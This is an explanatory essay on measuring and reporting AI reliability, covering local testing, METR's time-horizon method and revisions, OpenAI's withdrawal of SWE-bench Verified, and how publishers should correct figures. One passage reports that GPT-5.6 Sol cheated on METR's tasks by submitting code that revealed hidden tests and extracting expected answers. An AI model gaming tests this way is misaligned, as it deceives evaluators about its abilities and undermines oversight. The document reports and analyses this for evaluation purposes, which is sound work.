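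Even an imperfect predictor can direct reviewers to cases that are more likely to contain errors. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 summaries, and 60 contain a serious error. A predictor flags 200 as risky, including 45 of the faulty ones, which leaves 15 faulty summaries among the other 800, a rate of 1.9%. By checking the flagged summaries thoroughly, staff can find three-quarters of the faulty ones while reading a fifth of the total, but they can't promise a patient that an unflagged summary is correct. The hospital would also have to check a sample of the unflagged summaries to estimate how many faulty ones the predictor missed.

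### What to tell a user who can't run a test

A patient or a self-employed translator won't gather 300 cases and two independent experts, but the deployer can give them the rate for the closest type of case as a count, such as "About 2 in 100 letters like this contain a serious error." If no one has tested that type, the deployer should say so instead of quoting a general average. The deployer can also give the risk over repeated use. At a 2% failure rate, someone who relies on 20 separate answers has about a 33% chance of getting at least one failure (1 − 0.98²⁰).

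Users can do more with a specific check than with a percentage. The Swiss avalanche service gives skiers warning signs to look for and advice that depends on their experience. Similarly, a clinic can ask patients to compare the medicine and dose in a letter with the label on the box, and a legal service can tell clients to open every citation. Either can also reserve some tasks for trained staff, just as the avalanche service advises inexperienced skiers to stay on open runs when the danger is considerable.

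People who regularly use a system can keep a tally of its errors. A translator who carefully checks 30 varied passages and finds no serious errors has evidence that fewer than about 10% of passages contain one. That is enough to catch a system that fails a third of the time, but not enough to justify using its contract translations unchecked.

### Who should pay for local testing

The law firm's test would involve 400 requests and 800 drafts. Suppose each of the two lawyers needs 30 minutes to list the relevant cases for a request, a review takes 15 minutes, and scoring a draft or final memo takes 10. The test would then take about 870 hours. If the assistant saved 20 minutes per memo and the firm wrote 1,000 memos a year, the firm would need about two and a half years to recover that time. A small firm would reasonably decline to run the test, and might then use the assistant without any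 test.

Reynolds doesn't require a firm to carry out the full design before it starts. The firm can instead check a modest number of closed files, run the assistant alongside ordinary work without using its memos, and keep a log of incidents. These checks support only a narrower use of the assistant, and the firm should record which risks it has not measured.

Several firms could also share the work. If ten contributed 40 requests each, they would have 400 in total and could see how much the rate varies between firms. Each firm would still know little about its own rate, since 40 clean cases support only the claim that it is below about 7%.

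Reynolds holds developers responsible for the uses they advertise and for foreseeable failures, and deployers for their own decisions. Testing costs can be divided the same way. A developer that advertises an assistant for employment law should pay to test that use and to provide the scoring guide and the software for running local tests, because it can spread these costs over its customers. The deployer should pay to sample its own cases and measure its own review procedure, since it chose the procedure and benefits from the result.

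This division works less well when the people at risk are neither buyer nor seller. A hospital gains staff time from an AI tool, but patients bear much of the harm from its errors, so the hospital may test less than patients would want. Public funding could pay for the missing tests, or insurers could require them, particularly at small hospitals. If the developer pays, the hospital should still choose the cases and appoint the scorers, because the developer could otherwise select records on which its system does well.

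## Checking, correcting and withdrawing figures after publication

A published average goes out of date when the developer updates the system, just as a local test does. The publisher may also find a mistake in the figure or discover that the test has become too easy for the newest models. Two measures of how well AI writes software have had these problems. METR has revised its time horizon several times and still publishes it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped create, and urged other developers to stop reporting their scores on it.

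### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that METR estimates a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its running list of estimates, describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. The version it released in January 2026 has 228.
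2. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so experts estimate them.
3. The model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In a March 2026 post, METR gives the curve as

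*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and its results imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Estimated success rate |
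|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. Someone who has heard only "12 hours" would not expect the model to fail nearly 20% of one-hour tasks.

A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may still reliably complete some of them and reliably fail others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer with one such task therefore probably has one that the model will reliably complete or reliably fail, but she can't tell which from the horizon.

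### What the number does not mean

In January 2026 METR published a note on how people misread the original time horizon paper, written by one of its main authors. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. The hours measure how long the task takes a person, and a model that succeeds is usually much faster.

The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's software horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Dividing that by 40 to 100 gives 3 to 7 minutes, which would be a better first guess for a company that wants an agent to click through its booking system.

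Even for software, a 50% horizon of five hours doesn't mean that a firm can delegate every task shorter than five hours. The note points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because a failure does serious harm or is hard to notice. Many deployers would prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. To measure it, METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, and a model with a 99% success rate would fail only three of them. Fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be faulty, because if 2% were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any length and METR would have to give every model a horizon of zero. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number comes from the assumed shape of the curve, as there are too few short tasks to measure it.

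METR also bases its human task times on people who are new to the project. Employees who know the code would often finish sooner, so a "two-hour" task may take them much less than two hours.

Results from inside AI companies suggest how much these differences matter. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents could handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark results to newer models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He notes that experts may do METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. He compares against other people's extrapolations, so his results don't show that METR measured its own tasks incorrectly.

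OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on its agents, estimates that they completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. This sounds more favourable than Naam's 16 minutes, but the two are compatible if success falls slowly as tasks get longer, as it does on the curve for Opus 4.6. OpenAI also found that success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a single horizon would not describe both jobs even within one company.

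### Few long tasks, but a steadier trend

The January note acknowledges that any one model's horizon is imprecise. Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. One cause was a shortage of long tasks. Later that month, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31, and the times for the rest were estimates.

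Outside commentators focused on the same weakness. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's abilities ended. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real.

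The January note still defends the long-run trend, a doubling of the horizon every six to seven months since 2019. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error in one model's horizon has little effect on the slope. For example, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of about 12 hours. Between these two models, the horizon grew 180-fold, or doubled every 4.7 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, the doubling time would rise only to 5.4 months.

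ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this more fully by reanalysing METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would also distort the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related concern that errors in the estimated times for long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

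Even if the doubling time is constant, models may not be improving by equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were little harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

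### Two revisions in three months

When METR switched to a larger collection of tasks in January 2026, many of its published time horizons changed. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The time horizons' doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of the changes came from the new selection of tasks rather than mistakes in the old calculation.

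METR printed the old and new values side by side, which helps readers avoid mixing them. But it had re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, so some had just an old value. For example, Grok 4 had an old horizon of 109 minutes. Comparing that with GPT-5's new horizon of 214 minutes makes GPT-5 look almost twice as capable, but GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks was only 138 minutes.

The March revision corrected a mistake. METR's software had included a penalty for steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%.

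METR then tested other reasonable choices, mostly using Opus 4.6. Fitting different curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

In one test, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, when it had actually failed some, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks to account for, the software could fit a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A buyer who compares two models by their horizons would not expect better results to produce a lower number.

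METR left the estimate at 12 hours because most of the alternative estimates fell within the wide interval it had already published. The alternatives also don't all change the estimate in the same direction. METR thought random errors in the human times might have inflated Opus 4.6's horizon enough to justify cutting it by 25% to 40%, whereas ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

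### When the test can no longer measure the model

METR had already acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the enlarged collection of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

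In June METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into another problem. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it sent in early answers that contained code to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
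|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

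Publishing all three figures was better than choosing one. Published alone, 11.3 hours would have suggested that Sol was slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, and 270 hours would have looked like a sudden leap. In this case the caveat reached readers, because The Decoder's article gave the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and reported that METR trusted none of the values.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The post's unflattering account of cheating is some evidence that OpenAI did not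 use the review to protect its image, but readers still can't rule out that OpenAI's right to block conclusions affected what METR chose to write. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR at least had the right to disclose redactions.

In August, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models with no published horizon. METR explains that a measurement takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, that its staff have limited time, and that it prioritizes evaluations used to assess the risks of autonomous AI. It publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. A missing horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model did badly, though METR may have a measurement that it doesn't trust.

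METR has also tried other kinds of test. It gave Opus 5.5 five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. In the first trial, which used the training contest, the estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

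METR published its newest capability results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Adding only longer coding tasks would have extended METR's chart without revealing this weakness. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

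### OpenAI's withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix. The model has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to check the repair. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

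OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had investigated whether the benchmark itself was limiting scores.

It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

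- In 49 problems, the tests required particular details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 26, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

The 59.4% is the flawed share of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, so quoting it as the share for all of SWE-bench Verified is a mistake. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model had trouble with, and unfair tests are more likely among these. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are also flawed. Even 16.4% is well above the 5% to 10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had previously estimated, according to its *SWE-bench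 Verified*.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on test problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Its reasoning on one of them included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each model could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the description for some problems.

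This method has limits. GPT-5 was shown the correct repair and could have revealed hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for this. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass if they had seen a problem before, but it did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. Two of the models it questioned compete with its own, but it reported contamination in its own model first.

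Unfair tests lower a model's score, while contamination raises it by an amount that probably differs between models. METR could correct its March mistake by rerunning the calculation, but OpenAI had no way to adjust 80.9% to the right score. If the flaws made all 82 problems impossible to solve fairly, the highest possible score without memorization would be 83.6%, so a model scoring 80.9% could have solved nearly all the other problems, or solved fewer of them and answered some problems from memory.

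There is still a case for keeping the old scores available, because a model that scores 80% is very probably a better programmer than one that scores 20%, despite the test's faults. Epoch AI has kept its results online but labelled them "Flawed". The label is less useful to a firm choosing between models that score 79% and 81%. Such a firm should ignore the difference and try both models on its own code.

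In February 2026 OpenAI recommended another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. In July it withdrew its support for Pro as well. Developers that followed OpenAI's advice had to change benchmarks twice in five months, which is a good reason to set a review date for a replacement on the day it goes into use.

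### Deciding when to correct

A publisher should decide in advance what would make it change a figure. Otherwise it may be quicker to fix errors that made its product look bad than errors that made it look good.

| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the data or calculation | METR's penalty for steep curves | Replace the figure and explain the mistake |
| A changed test | METR's larger collection of tasks | Publish old and new results separately |
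| A changed system | A new model behind the same product name | Mark the old figure as historical and retest |
| New results that widen the known spread | A customer with an unexpectedly high error rate | Update the average and the range |
| A test that no longer measures the ability | SWE-bench Verified | Withdraw the figure |
| Repeated misreading | "The model can work alone for 12 hours" | Rewrite the claim |

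The hypothetical developer with ten deployments published an average failure rate of 2.0% and a prediction interval of 0.2% to 10% for a new customer. Suppose an eleventh customer also runs 10,000 tasks and has a failure rate of 14%. The interval may still have been right, because a 95% interval should miss about one new customer in 20. But repeating the calculation with all 11 customers gives an average of 3.1% and an interval of about 0.1% to 20%. The chance that a new customer's rate will exceed 5% rises from about 9% to about 18%.

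The developer should publish that update, since a customer who can tolerate a rate of up to 5% might now decide differently. If the eleventh customer's rate had been 3%, the average would have risen to 2.1% and the interval would hardly have moved, so a line in a public log would have been enough. The developer should log every change but send notices only about changes that could affect a decision, so that customers don't learn to ignore them.

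Withdrawing a figure is justified when the publisher can't tell how large the error is or which direction it goes, and no narrower claim would be sound. The publisher should first check whether it can narrow the claim instead, as METR did in its notice about 16 hours, which removed support for the highest horizons but left the rest of the chart in use.

### Marking the old figure

Deleting a wrong number leaves readers who have already copied it with no way to find out what happened. The publisher should keep the old value on the page, marked as superseded, with the new value, the date, the reason and the direction of the error. For the eleventh customer, the developer could write:

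> We updated these figures on 1 October 2026. We previously reported an average error rate of 2.0% for version 4.2 and an expected range of 0.2% to 10% for new customers. An eleventh customer has since had a rate of 14%. The average is now 3.1% and the expected range is 0.1% to 20%. The earlier calculation contained no mistake. If you chose the assistant because you expected a rate below 10%, we suggest checking a sample of your own tasks.

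Epoch AI's log for SWE-bench Verified is a good example to follow. Epoch gives each entry a version number and states whether it expects existing scores to change. In February 2026 Epoch improved the software that lets models work on the problems, and scores rose significantly. Epoch re-ran key models and limited its default chart to results from the new version, so that readers would not mistake better test software for better models.

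METR's log is less complete. The entry for 3 March mentions a mistake that "affected our measurements", but readers have to find its size and direction in the separate post. Adding a clause such as "recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%" would have been enough.

The notice also has to appear where people will find the old claim. In June 2026, four months after OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, the top of OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) still described the benchmark as a more reliable way to evaluate models. The page had a line about a February 2025 update, but no notice of the withdrawal beside it. Someone who followed an old link could easily have chosen a model by its score on the benchmark. Printing the version and date inside a chart lets readers check whether a shared copy is still current.

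### Whom to notify

A correction notice on a website reaches only people who come back to look, so when a developer publishes a figure, it should start a list of the people who receive it directly: customers, resellers, auditors, regulators and anyone who saw a restricted version. It can then write to them if the figure changes, as the FTC required Workado to write to its customers after the settlement.

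If a correction is bad news, the order in which the developer tells people matters. A developer that learns one customer had a 14% failure rate should first contact the customers most like that one. If that customer's documents were handwritten forms, others with handwritten forms need to hear the same day and may need to add a human check. Resellers come next, since they may still be advertising the old average. The developer can then contact journalists and researchers, starting with those whose articles quoting the figure are most widely read.

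Evaluators have fewer direct customers, but other people build on their numbers. One example in METR's January note is a model from the AI Futures Project that predicts when AI will be able to automate coding. Changing one assumption about how fast time horizons will grow changes its forecast from 2028 to 2050. Forecasters who use METR's data therefore need to hear about a correction to the trend, even if no company would choose a different model because of it. METR also publishes its data and analysis code, which let ErnestScribbler check the results and ask for the one missing piece of information.

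### Tracking misquotation

People can also misreport a figure that was correct when published. According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people read too much into the time horizon graph "in a bunch of ways". Newsroom America's article, for example, gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but METR's original data from March 2025 showed about seven. Four months matches the trend since 2023 in the January 2026 version, so somebody probably mixed up the two versions.

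Omissions are harder to spot than wrong numbers. Lee's article includes METR's estimate that Opus 4.6 "can complete tasks that would take a human programmer 12 hours", but omits that METR expects the model to fail half of them. It does give the full confidence interval, which most short accounts would leave out.

To track such errors, the publisher can search once a month for its name and the figure, and record whether each quotation includes the correct number and version, the success rate, the range and the kind of task. It should count an article only once, even if many sites have copied it. It can then ask for corrections, starting with advertisements and its own resellers, where a wrong figure is most likely to affect a purchase. A request is more likely to succeed if it includes a replacement sentence of about the same length.

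The publisher can also use the records to check whether its own wording is at fault. Suppose 35 of 50 quotations leave out the range. That is 70% (95% confidence interval about 56% to 81%), which is too common to blame on a few careless writers. The publisher moves the range into the same sentence as the average, and three months later 20 of 50 new quotations leave it out. This improvement of 30 percentage points (interval roughly 11 to 49) is unlikely to be chance, though different journalists may have written the second set.

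Chatbots need a separate check because they may repeat an old figure long after the publisher has corrected its page. Each month, the publisher can ask several chatbots for the current figure, with and without web search. If they keep giving the old figure, the publisher can put the old and new figures in one sentence near the top of the page, so that a search for either finds the correction.
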